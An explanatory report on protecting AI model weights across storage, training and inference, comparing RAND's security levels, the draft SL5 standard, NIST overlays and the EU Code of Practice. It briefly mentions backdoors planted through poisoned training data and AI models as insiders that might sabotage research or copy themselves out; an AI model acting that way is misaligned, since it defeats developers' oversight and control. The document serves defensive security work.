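# Securing model weights in storage, training and inference: why the threats differ and how one control changes between them

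## Model weights and the three states they pass through

Model weights are the numbers inside an AI model, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, distinguishes a model, which is a neural network's architecture plus its weights, from an AI system, which is a model integrated into something larger.

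Weight security concerns who can obtain, change or copy a model's weights. It is harder than guarding a single secret file because the weights are rarely in one place. Some copies are stored on disks, a training run keeps updating another, and many machines hold further copies while they answer requests. A developer can write one set of rules for all these copies or analyse the threats to each kind separately, depending on how much the kinds differ.

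This report covers closed-weight models, whose developers intend to keep the weights secret. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes in its report on securing AI model weights that guarding particular copies against theft serves no purpose once a developer has published the weights.

### Why a stolen copy is useful

Model weights are valuable because someone who holds them does not have to repeat the work of producing them. RAND lists training data, algorithmic improvements and a great deal of computation among the things needed to build such a model from scratch, with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

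According to RAND, the only things the thief needs besides the weights are enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture. Inference is the work of running a trained model to produce answers. RAND put its cost in 2024 at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is the structure that the weights fit into. A developer can hardly count on keeping it secret, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees need to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

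A developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy of its model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos notes that companies with closed-weight models can impose safeguards because the models run on machines the companies control. Those safeguards stop working once somebody else runs the weights. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests gives little lasting protection either. Thiergart (2025) warns in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that whoever steals the weights can remove the safety training.

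### One model from training to service

The weights of a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would occupy 2 terabytes (TB) at 2 bytes per parameter. A thief would need all 2 TB to run the model at this precision. Training the model would take far more memory.

The computation happens on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Each accelerator is paired with a host, an ordinary computer with its own operating system. The host matters for security because it commonly handles data going to and from the accelerator. The preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for accelerators that can protect a model even after an attacker has compromised the host.

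After each batch of training data, the run computes a gradient for every weight, a number that indicates how a change in that weight would affect the model's error. An optimizer then turns the gradients into updates. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight: one of past gradients (momentum) and one of their squares (variance). Training that does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight, so that small updates do not vanish in rounding. These three items are the optimizer data. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing the memory needs of training, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that accounting. Applied to the invented model, it gives these sizes:

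| Item | Bytes per parameter | In training memory | In a resumable checkpoint | In a serving copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB | 2 TB | 2 TB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 2 TB | – | – |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB | 4 TB | – |
| Momentum | 4 | 4 TB | 4 TB | – |
| Variance | 4 | 4 TB | 4 TB | – |
| **Total** | **16** | **16 TB** | **14 TB** | **2 TB** |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training, often with the data needed to resume. It can omit the gradients, because the run computes new ones at the next step. But it must include the optimizer's momentum and variance if the run is to continue as if uninterrupted, because these values accumulate over earlier steps.

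The 14 TB estimate is about right compared with published checkpoint sizes, though perhaps a little low. MLCommons, the organisation behind the MLPerf benchmarks, gives 15 TB for a model of 1 trillion parameters, 13.2 TB of it optimizer data. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives 18 TB at the same scale. Across these figures, a resumable checkpoint is roughly seven to nine times the size of the weights alone. Leaner training recipes reduce that multiple. *M+Adam* (2026), a paper on low-precision training, puts the master weights and optimizer states together at 7 or 8 bytes per parameter, which would give the invented model a checkpoint of 7 or 8 TB.

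A thief who only wants to run the model does not need most of that data. In the 16-byte accounting, a resumable checkpoint contains the weights twice, once in 16-bit and once in 32-bit form, and either copy is enough to run the model. A thief who took the whole 14 TB could also continue the training run from where the developer had saved it.

Developers save checkpoints during training because hardware fails. Usually, every machine in the cluster must finish its share of a step before the next can begin, so one broken component can halt them all. MLCommons cites Meta's training of its Llama 3 models, in which 16,000 accelerators suffered 419 failures in 54 days. Using a rule of thumb of about 20 checkpoints between expected failures, it estimates 155 checkpoints a day for a cluster of that size, or one every 9.3 minutes. For the invented model, that means writing about 2.2 petabytes (2,200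 TB) a day. The frequency is a planning estimate, not a record of what developers do, and it counts every checkpoint written, though developers may keep far fewer.

Large checkpoints are usually split into shards that different machines write in parallel. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training very large models, describes a format in which each shard includes its position within the full weights, so that a cluster with a different layout can load the checkpoint. This is convenient for the developer, but it would also save a thief who had all the shards from having to reproduce the original cluster's layout.

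When training ends, the developer can export the 2 TB of weights without the optimizer data. The accelerators in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* have about 298 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, so the weights would fill nearly all the memory of seven. That would leave little memory for computation, so a practical installation would need at least eight. The 16 TB of training memory would require 54 of the same accelerators, even without intermediate results.

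A replica is a complete loaded copy of a model that answers requests, and a busy service needs several. *TENT* (2026), a paper on moving data between machines, describes a cluster of 256 GPUs that serves models of around a trillion parameters, with each copy spread over 16 GPUs, so the cluster has room for 16 replicas. The invented model, served in the same way, would have 16 copies of its 2 TB of weights in accelerator memory, or 32 TB in total. Developers can also serve a model at lower precision. At 1 byte per parameter, each replica would hold 1 TB, and a thief would have half as much data to copy.

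### Stored, training and serving copies

The invented model has now been in three states. In the *stored state*, its weights are files on disks, backups or removable media, and no computation is running on them. In the *training state*, the weights are in accelerator memory, where a training run repeatedly changes them. In the *serving state*, the weights are also in accelerator memory, but they stay fixed while the model answers requests.

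Each copy of a model's weights has its own state, and one model can have copies in all three states at once. For example, while a training run updates the current weights, last night's checkpoint is on a disk and an earlier version may be serving employees. A transfer between machines takes weights from one state to another, or from one place to another within the same state. Loading a replica takes weights from storage to inference, and saving a checkpoint takes them from training to storage. The source normally keeps its copy, so a transfer usually creates an additional one.

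Weights often move over a network, but they don't have to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues propose that staff carry the weights on encrypted physical media when a transfer out of an isolated zone exceeds a set limit on outbound data.

Reinforcement learning uses inference during training, so the weights do not simply pass from training to storage to inference. The model generates answers, a procedure scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights in response. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, explains that real systems generate the answers with a separate inference engine, a program built to run models quickly, while the training software keeps the weights, gradients and optimizer data. The trainer must therefore send new weights to the engine after every update, or the engine will keep generating from old ones.

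These transfers are large and routine. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of one such system, the trainer sends about 260 GB of weights to six engines after every step, and each update takes 15 to 18 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports a much faster method, in which 256 training GPUs write directly to 128 inference GPUs and refresh a 1-trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds. In both cases, engineers were trying to move weights quickly, which is in some tension with making them hard to remove.

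The engines' copies exist for training, but they count as serving copies because their weights stay fixed between refreshes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that enforces this by making any generation step in progress wait for the update, so no step mixes two versions of the weights.

Some of these versions never become files. *ModelLess* (2026), which describes a system for serving models on shared GPUs, notes that the weights in use during reinforcement learning "have no home in storage". A new engine that joins such a run copies its weights from one already running. If the two are on the same machine, the running engine first writes a snapshot into shared memory. This snapshot is separate from the working copy on the accelerator and is not a file on a disk, so an inventory of disks and accelerators would miss it. It is best counted with the serving copy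 that produced it.

### Three harms and who might cause them

*Theft* means that an outsider gets a usable copy of the weights. It differs from hijacking access to a running model, which criminals already do on a large scale. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reports that a decoy AI service set up by the security company Symantec received more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them searches for exposed models or attempts to use stolen access keys. Hijackers use the owner's computing power, and the owner can stop them by closing the connection or cancelling the key, but has no comparable remedy once the weights are stolen. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

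*Tampering* means changing the weights without authority. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call it sabotage when the aim is to make the model worse and subversion when the aim is to make it serve the attacker. Their examples of subversion include a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase. An attacker can do this without editing the weight files. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route, in which the developer's own training run writes the malicious behaviour into the weights.

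*Uncontrolled copying* means that more copies exist than anyone tracks or can revoke. It can happen without an attacker, as when a researcher copies a checkpoint to a convenient machine and forgets it there. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's list of routes to theft includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, so an untracked copy can weaken security before anyone steals it.

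In information security terms, theft of weights breaches confidentiality, which is the secrecy of information. Tampering breaches integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne define as data and systems remaining authentic and uncorrupted. Uncontrolled copying need not breach either at first, since every stray copy may be accurate and held by an authorised employee. It still weakens both, because a developer cannot guard, check or delete a copy it does not know about. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not their integrity, so its findings should not be read as conclusions about tampering.

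Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes possible attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals seeking money to well-resourced state operations. RAND's five security levels grade defences by the strongest attacker they should withstand. Insiders already have access that other attackers must gain. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes an official definition of insider risk that covers both deliberate and unwitting harm, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues extend the category to AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out. Operators of rented machines physically hold the hardware that runs someone else's weights, and their staff or intruders could exploit that access. States have the greatest means, and the draft SL5 standard assumes operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. States can also work through the other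 groups, since RAND's list of ways to reach the weights includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate.

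## The case for one security standard for every copy

A developer with a single security standard decides how much protection a model needs and applies it to every copy, whether on a backup disk, in a training run or answering requests. The main argument for this approach is that a thief gets much the same thing from any copy. Someone who has the weights can run the model, whether the weights came from a file or from an accelerator's memory.

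Some copies are worth more to a thief than others. A resumable checkpoint is somewhat more valuable than a serving copy because the thief could continue the training run, while a checkpoint from early in training is less valuable because the model is unfinished. A serving copy at reduced precision may give slightly worse answers. But every copy except an early checkpoint would spare a thief most of the cost of training, so the differences are too small to justify protecting one kind of copy poorly.

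### Attackers take the weakest route

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can choose which one to go after. RAND (2024) notes that a thief can still get the weights from an additional, less secure copy, even if a system's security is otherwise comprehensive. Strength against one kind of attack also does not make up for weakness against another. Excellent software security, for instance, does not stop an employee who has taken a bribe.

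Some invented numbers show how much the weakest route matters. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing the weights from storage, a 1% chance of stealing them from a training run and a 20% chance of stealing them from a serving machine. If these chances are independent, a thief who tries all three routes has a 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80), or 21.6%, chance of succeeding. Halving the risk in both storage and training would lower that only to 20.8%, while halving the risk in serving alone would lower it to 11.8%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since one stolen password may open several systems, but the original total would still be between 20% (the largest of the three chances) and 22% (their sum).

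Real break-ins have followed this pattern. In RAND's account of the attack on the Sands Hotel, the intruders entered through a poorly protected test server, took a senior systems engineer's credentials from it and used them to reach the rest of the network. The attackers who stole customer data from Target got in through a heating and ventilation contractor that had access to its network. A research copy of a model on a lightly guarded machine would offer a similar way in, though neither case involved model weights.

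The weakest-route argument shows that every copy should have about equally strong protection, but the same measures may not achieve this everywhere. A developer can lock a backup drive in a safe, for example, but not a machine that has to answer requests.

### RAND's attacks and security levels

The idea of a single scale for weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report, which starts from the ways someone could steal the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, reviewed published sources and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, including stolen credentials, supply chain attacks, physical break-ins and human intelligence. It found evidence that most of the vectors had been used in real attacks. It also included some that experts considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said had been used without becoming public.

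Most of these attacks could give an attacker access to a copy of the weights in any state. Bribery, a stolen password or an unknown software flaw can each be used to reach a checkpoint, a training cluster or a replica. At least three attacks need a running model: prompt-triggered code execution, model extraction (reconstructing the weights from the model's answers) and model distillation (training another model to imitate it).

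RAND then rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for five categories of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It placed a defence against an attack in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack, then adjusted the lists after further discussion with experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures it adds for weights |
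|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists making a moderate effort | Storage only on servers, encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Centralised storage, access only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing |
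| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, except in production use |

Confidential computing means running code in hardware-isolated memory designed so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The higher levels also require more overlapping defences, with two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND is less confident about stopping stronger attackers. It defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the relevant attackers, but SL5 as a system that could only "plausibly be claimed" to do so, and in 2024 it considered SL5 unachievable. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels, with some believing that the SL3 measures would stop everyone and others that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

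RAND's security levels depend on the attacker, not on what a copy is doing. RAND considered five environments (training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and installation at another organisation), but its overview gives one list of measures per level rather than one per environment. Similarly, because the defences needed against criminal groups and disgruntled employees only partly overlap, RAND combined both sets at SL3. A developer could likewise combine every measure that storage, training or inference requires, though some copies would then get protection they do not need.

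RAND did create a separate five-level scale in a later report, but it covers algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind AI progress), not weights. RAND argues that developers can centralise weights, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

Still, the 2024 framework sets the same goal for every copy but does not settle how much the measures for reaching it should differ. RAND lists measures for stored weights separately from those for weights in transport and use, and puts confidential computing in the second group. It describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its feasibility ratings assume an attack on an average technology company with basic defences, so they cannot be used to judge whether weights are easier to steal from a training cluster than from a backup disk.

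### Transfers and audits

Separate rules for storage, training and inference could leave gaps when weights move between these states. This is an inference from how weights move, not a finding from a known theft. Weights can move between the three states in six directions, and four of these are routine: a training run saves a checkpoint, a restarted run loads one, a new replica loads weights from storage, and in reinforcement learning the trainer sends updated weights to inference engines.

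Each time weights move, somebody has to decide which rules apply. Storage rules written for disks and serving rules written for accelerator memory would both miss, for example, the shared-memory snapshot from which a new inference engine copies its weights. A standard that applies to every copy covers the snapshot automatically, at least on paper, while separate rules cover it only if whoever wrote them thought of it. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, states the broader principle in its specification for AI data centres, where it asks for protection in storage, in transmission and during processing.

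A single standard should also be easier to audit, though this too is an inference. With three sets of rules, an auditor must first work out whether each copy is in storage, training or inference, and in reinforcement learning that can mean following weights from training to serving after every step. One standard would let the auditor find every copy and check each against the same requirements. The checking may not be much quicker, because a disk and a training cluster need different tests even for the same requirement.

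A single rating would also be harder for a developer to misuse. Suppose a developer protects its stored weights to SL4 but its serving copies only to SL2. With a separate rating for each state, it could truthfully advertise the SL4 rating, although a thief would be more likely to target the SL2 copies. If one rating had to cover every copy, the developer could claim only SL2.

RAND argues for shared benchmarks as a way to compare developers. General security frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements, and RAND warns that organisations can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. Several AI companies have promised in published policies to strengthen security for more capable models, and outsiders need a way to judge what those promises mean. However, RAND also cautions that an overly prescriptive framework may draw an organisation's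 attention away from its particular needs and towards a predefined list.

### RAND's controls for SL3

The 2024 levels were a guide to the security needed against each kind of attacker. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns one of those levels into a standardised framework of 262 controls. RAND adapted these from NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. The framework is meant to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders, and RAND designed it to be introduced in steps within six to 12 months.

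The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. In 2024, RAND judged eight of its 38 vectors infeasible for attackers up to the SL3 category, which left at most 30. It has evidently changed the list or some of the ratings since then.

RAND's summary presents the 262 controls as one framework for protecting model weights, but it does not make clear whether any control has different requirements for copies in storage, training and serving. The SL3 framework is therefore good evidence that a common standard can be specific enough to implement, but not that the same rules suit every kind of copy.

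### The draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard applies the common approach to defence against much stronger attackers. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes RAND's 38 attack vectors and five security levels as a blueprint for protecting weights.

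The draft's attacker is the billion-dollar state operation described earlier, which has expertise years ahead of anything public, and has infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft is broader than RAND's 2024 report because its goals include protecting the integrity and availability of models as well as their confidentiality.

The draft has 43 controls, compared with 262 for SL3, because it deliberately covers only preparations that take years, such as constructing secure buildings, persuading chip makers to add security features and setting up staff vetting. The full standard is meant to build on existing government baselines for highly sensitive systems.

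An online copy of Thiergart and colleagues' draft, marked as updated on 4 June 2026, is still version 0.1 and still has 43 controls. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* in that copy describes the same network as it did in March. The copy is not on the task force's website, so it may not be an official release.

#### The isolated network and the Weight Enclave

The draft places model development, training and internal use on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The network can span several buildings joined by encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic. An air gap makes remote theft much harder but not impossible, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 attack vectors.

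Within this network, the systems that work directly on protected weights sit in a further isolated zone, which the draft calls a Weight Enclave. These include systems for training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model). Any system that needs direct access to the weights belongs in an enclave, whatever it uses them for.

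The same rules then apply to all these systems. An enclave may run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Its accelerators must prove their identity to each other before exchanging data, encrypt what they exchange and keep the host out of memory that holds sensitive data. At least two people must authorise operations on the weights. The racks need shielding that weakens electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, because a capable state could extract information from them. The enclave must also be in a single facility, with a hardware limit on the data that leaves it.

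Systems that do not need the weights stay outside the enclave and send requests to the model. For example, if a model in the enclave designs an experiment for automated AI research, only the experiment's code has to leave. That code then runs on a confined machine elsewhere in the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues allow less thoroughly reviewed code there because the machine has no direct access to the weights.

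This design works well when weights move between training and serving. If a trainer and its inference engines are in the same enclave, the weights can pass from one to the other after every step without leaving the enclave or coming under different rules. It would not matter much if the developer couldn't easily tell whether a particular copy counted as training or serving.

But common rules also burden work that might not need all of them. The draft bans interactive coding environments from Weight Enclaves, so an interpretability researcher could not open a notebook to try a new way of examining the weights, but would have to write the code elsewhere and have it tested and signed first. This adds little work for a serving program that rarely changes, but much more for exploratory research.

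The enclave does not always cover stored weights. For transfers above the outbound limit, the draft requires someone to carry an encrypted drive from one enclave to another, and during the trip the stored weights are outside both. Rules about signed code and accelerator memory do not protect the drive, because no computation is running on it. Its security depends on the encryption, the keys and the people carrying it, so even this draft needs some protection specific to the stored state.

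#### What the draft leaves out

The SL5 network has no publicly accessible components, so the draft covers a developer's internal use of a model but not a service that answers requests from the public. Thiergart and colleagues exclude such services because they mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating its AI research. They expect more of the value of that developer's most capable models to come from internal research and less from sales to customers.

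The exclusion matters because a developer that also sells access to the same model needs copies outside the SL5 network, and a thief who cannot get into a Weight Enclave would try those instead. The draft can give a model SL5 protection only while every copy of its weights stays within the rules. A developer could meet that condition by keeping its most capable model internal and selling access to a different one.

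RAND made a similar exception in 2024, when it required complete network isolation at SL5 "except for production use". It called for more research into devices that could keep weights sealed inside while still letting a model answer requests. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with strict partitions between systems and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND believes that developers could build these facilities with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response. Operators can probably restrict who sends requests much more tightly in those uses than in a commercial service. RAND planned the facilities around inference, so the proposal also shows that a common security level doesn't require a common design.

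## The case for analysing each state separately

A security control works only under certain conditions, and those conditions can change when weights move between storage, training and serving. A backup can stay encrypted for months, but a rule that weights must always stay encrypted would make serving impossible, because a model needs decrypted weights to answer a request. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains that inference needs full access to the weights because methods of computing on encrypted data are not yet practical at the scale inference requires.

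Even if every copy deserves equal protection, a developer still has to work out which measures provide it in each state.

### Five questions to ask of any state

Common controls depend on five facts about a copy's setting. A developer can ask about each one before relying on a control.

The states differ in who or what must read the weights. Encryption and access lists work best when few people or programs need access to the weights. Nobody needs to read an archived checkpoint until someone restores it, but during a training run, software on every accelerator reads its share of the weights at every step.

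A developer can check a finished model for tampering by comparing the file with a fingerprint taken earlier. This check doesn't work during training, because every step changes the weights and so causes a mismatch even when nobody has tampered with them.

A limit on outbound data is useful only if the data that has to leave is much smaller than the weights. This is true of text answers but not of checkpoints, which contain the weights.

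Some safeguards become harder to apply as the number of copies grows because they need a person's attention. Having two employees approve each release is practical for a handful of backups, but much less so for a service that starts new replicas automatically when demand rises.

The protections available to a developer depend on whose machines hold the weights. It can lock its own server room and choose who enters, but on rented machines it has to trust the operator's locks and staff or use hardware designed to keep the operator out.

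Typical answers for the three states look like this:

| Question | Stored | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what must read the weights? | Nobody, until someone restores or loads them | Training software on every accelerator | Inference software on every replica |
| Should they change? | No | Yes, at every step | Only at planned updates |
| What data must leave? | A whole copy, but rarely | Checkpoints, and new weights for inference engines | Answers to requests |
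| How many copies exist? | As many as the developer keeps | One or several, spread over many accelerators | One per replica |
| Whose machines hold them? | The developer's or a cloud provider's | The developer's or a data centre operator's | The developer's, a cloud provider's or a customer's |

Two copies of the weights in the same state can have very different answers to the five questions. An inference engine inside a training cluster receives new weights after every step and takes requests only from the trainer, while a replica on a rented machine may keep the same weights for months and take requests from the public. Both copies are used for inference, but the engine has more in common with the training run beside it than with the replica. The five answers therefore matter more than the name of the state, which gives only a quick first guess at them.

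### Analyses that cover a single state

Several published analyses cover only part of a model's lifecycle. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic wrote about protecting models during inference and excluded training, fine-tuning and interpretability research. They warn that "insecure backups of the model weights may defeat their confidentiality", so a developer could follow all their advice on inference and still have the weights stolen from a backup.

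Pattern Labs and Anthropic also identify a copy of the weights that separate analyses of training and inference could easily both miss. If a developer trains a model on ordinary machines and then encrypts the weights for serving, the unencrypted original still exists. For models that need RAND's two highest security levels, they suggest either destroying that original or training the model inside protected hardware. They leave the design of such a training system to others.

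Pattern Labs and Anthropic give one good reason for treating states differently. They accept that a developer can keep encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, with less security than the machines that decrypt them, because the file is useless without its key. If the key is well protected elsewhere, the weights may be no easier to steal from a weakly guarded stored copy than from a heavily guarded decrypted one. Requiring the same safeguards for both would then add expense without much benefit.

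*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examines training instead. It compares widely used security standards with conditions in single-owner, single-tenant data centres that train frontier models, and finds that the standards were not designed for training. Conventional data centre security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving the building, whereas a training cluster generates enormous traffic between its own machines. The paper reports that the links between accelerators have no points where a defender could inspect that traffic. Monitoring tools that work on office networks may not keep up with it, and halting a run to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time.

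The foundation notes that the problem becomes "fractal" once an analyst adds inference, other hardware or other kinds of ownership. Its narrower analysis still had to cover storage, because training runs save checkpoints.

NIST drew a similar boundary in *SP 800-218A*, its guidance on secure software development for generative AI, which covers the development of models but not their deployment or operation.

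These scope limits are fairly weak evidence that each state needs different controls. An author may narrow a subject just to finish the work, and none of these analyses tested the same control in two states. The limits do show that specialists who studied one state closely did not assume their conclusions would apply to the others.

RAND's toolkit for AI security groups controls by life-cycle phase, but a developer can learn little from the grouping about where each control applies. The toolkit lists 19 controls for model weights under deployment, yet these include protecting weights while they are being generated, at rest and in transit. RAND also recommends regular backups in secure locations as a defence against model theft. This advice is questionable because a backup helps a developer recover from loss or tampering but also gives a thief another copy to steal.

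NIST's draft on the security of AI data centres, SP 800-239, analyses training and inference together. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft addresses access, management, computation and data storage. Some of the threats NIST identifies still apply mainly to one state. Interception of traffic between data centres threatens training runs that span several sites, while model distillation requires a model that answers queries, as it does during inference. NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026, so the draft may change.

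### Gaps, costs and a common target

Separate rules could miss the unencrypted original left over from training, for example, because the training team may consider its work finished while the serving team looks after only the encrypted copy.

Separate rules also cost more. The developer has to write and update three rulebooks, train staff to use them and pay for audits of each. Much of that work would be duplicated, because background checks and defences against stolen passwords hardly differ between a storage server and a training cluster.

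A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping one protection target and one list of controls, and varying only the details. The target sets which attackers every copy must withstand, as RAND's security levels do, and the details set what this requires in each state. For example, background checks can be identical everywhere, while the rules on who may read the weights can differ. If a copy fits two states or nobody has classified it, the strictest version applies. The rules would then require strong protection for the leftover original from the start, though it might not be applied in practice.

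This arrangement still gives every copy of a model the same rating, but someone has to judge whether different measures give comparable protection, which is harder than checking that every copy has the same measures.

### One control with three sets of values

NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue from which RAND adapted its SL3 controls, already lets organisations vary the details of a control. Many of its controls contain blanks, called parameters, for each organisation to fill in. An overlay, which is a document that adapts the catalogue to a particular use, can select controls, set parameter values and add guidance.

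Overlays can also change the wording of a control, but so far NIST seems to prefer keeping it fixed. In a draft outline of an overlay for AI systems, NIST (2026) gives 11 example controls. It adds guidance to all of them and fills in a parameter for one, but marks none as having a changed requirement.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 standard as an overlay on the same catalogue, SP 800-53. They chose this format because high-security organisations already use SP 800-53 and so can adopt the standard more easily, and because an overlay shows only what is new. An overlay allows differences between states but does not require them, and this one puts training and inference systems in the same kind of isolated zone.

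NIST fills in a parameter for one control, RA-05, which covers monitoring and scanning for vulnerabilities. The parameter is how often to scan software for known weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. NIST calls for scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. This works well for a model that changes a few times a year, but during training the model changes at every step, so a developer would have to decide which changes count as significant.

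Suppose that a thorough scan takes a machine out of use for 90 minutes, and that the invented model has 16 replicas. A developer could keep the text of RA-05 and use these values:

| | Stored | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to scan | Storage servers daily; any machine that reads an offline drive, before it connects | Each machine before it joins the run; the whole cluster at a weekly pause | Each replica daily, one at a time; again after a software change |
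| Cost | Brief loss of access to some files | 0.9% of training time for the weekly pause | 6.25% of serving capacity |

The values differ because the machines work together in different ways. A service can take one replica offline while the other 15 answer requests, so at 90 minutes each it can scan all 16 in a day. A training run usually has to stop during a scan because its machines work in step. Scanning the whole training cluster daily instead of weekly would raise the share of training time lost from 0.9% to 6.25%.

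But the weekly interval means that a new flaw could go unnoticed for seven days in training, compared with one day on a replica. The two intervals can meet a single protection target only if the training cluster is harder for attackers to reach. This may be true of an isolated cluster that takes no public requests. The weekly interval would be harder to justify for a cluster that many researchers can log in to, and the developer might need to pause the run more often or restrict their access. An overlay records the decision so that an auditor can question it, but doesn't establish that the values are right.

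Developers also need a rule for overlays that conflict. IL6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information, combines four sets of requirements. According to the online *SL5 Control Catalog*, each set takes precedence over the one before it where they conflict. If a developer applied that rule to its own overlays, a serving overlay could weaken the common baseline. Applying the stricter requirement would be safer for model weights, although it would sometimes impose measures that a state does not need.

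### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST has been slow to write its series of SP 800-53 overlays for AI. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released the annotated outline containing RA-05. The outline covers predictive AI, with examples such as screening job applicants and forecasting when equipment needs maintenance.

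At that point, NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027. It appears to have missed the first date. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no public draft of any overlay when it was updated on 20 October 2026, and the newest document there was still the January outline. That update also renamed the project, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

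The planned volume on security controls for AI developers is probably the most relevant to closed-weight models. NIST says the overlays will cover model weights, among other components, but they do not yet contain finished values that a developer could use.

The January outline shows how NIST might distinguish between states. It assigns each control to training, deployment or maintenance, or applies it continuously across all phases. These phases resemble the three states, but none of them corresponds to storage. NIST proposes to add a control on protecting information at rest, which could partly fill that gap.

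One of the assignments also shows how separate analysis can go wrong. The outline applies a control against exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, to deployment and maintenance but not to training. NIST assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during training, where ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. That may be reasonable for a model that predicts when a pump will fail, but it would be a poor assumption for a frontier model near the end of training, when a checkpoint is already well worth stealing. Because NIST wrote the assumption down, a frontier developer can see that this choice does not suit its model.

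NIST also assumes that organisations have implemented SP 800-53's moderate-impact baseline, a standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do serious but not severe harm. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high-impact baseline for centres that train frontier models. The higher baseline seems more appropriate for weights that a state might try to steal. NIST has said it will revisit its assumption.

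### Stored parameters and parameters in use in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does distinguish stored weights from weights in use. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its security measures apply to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* uses the term "model parameters" and sets separate objectives for preventing unauthorised access in three conditions:

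| Wording in the Code | Measure listed |
|---|---|
| "during transport and at rest" | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a dedicated security chip |
| "during temporary storage" | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents without power |
| "during use" | Confidential computing, as appropriate |

The same appendix calls for a secure register of every device and location where a developer stores parameters, which would help track how many copies exist. Further measures cover software interfaces to parameters "while in use", including limits on output rate.

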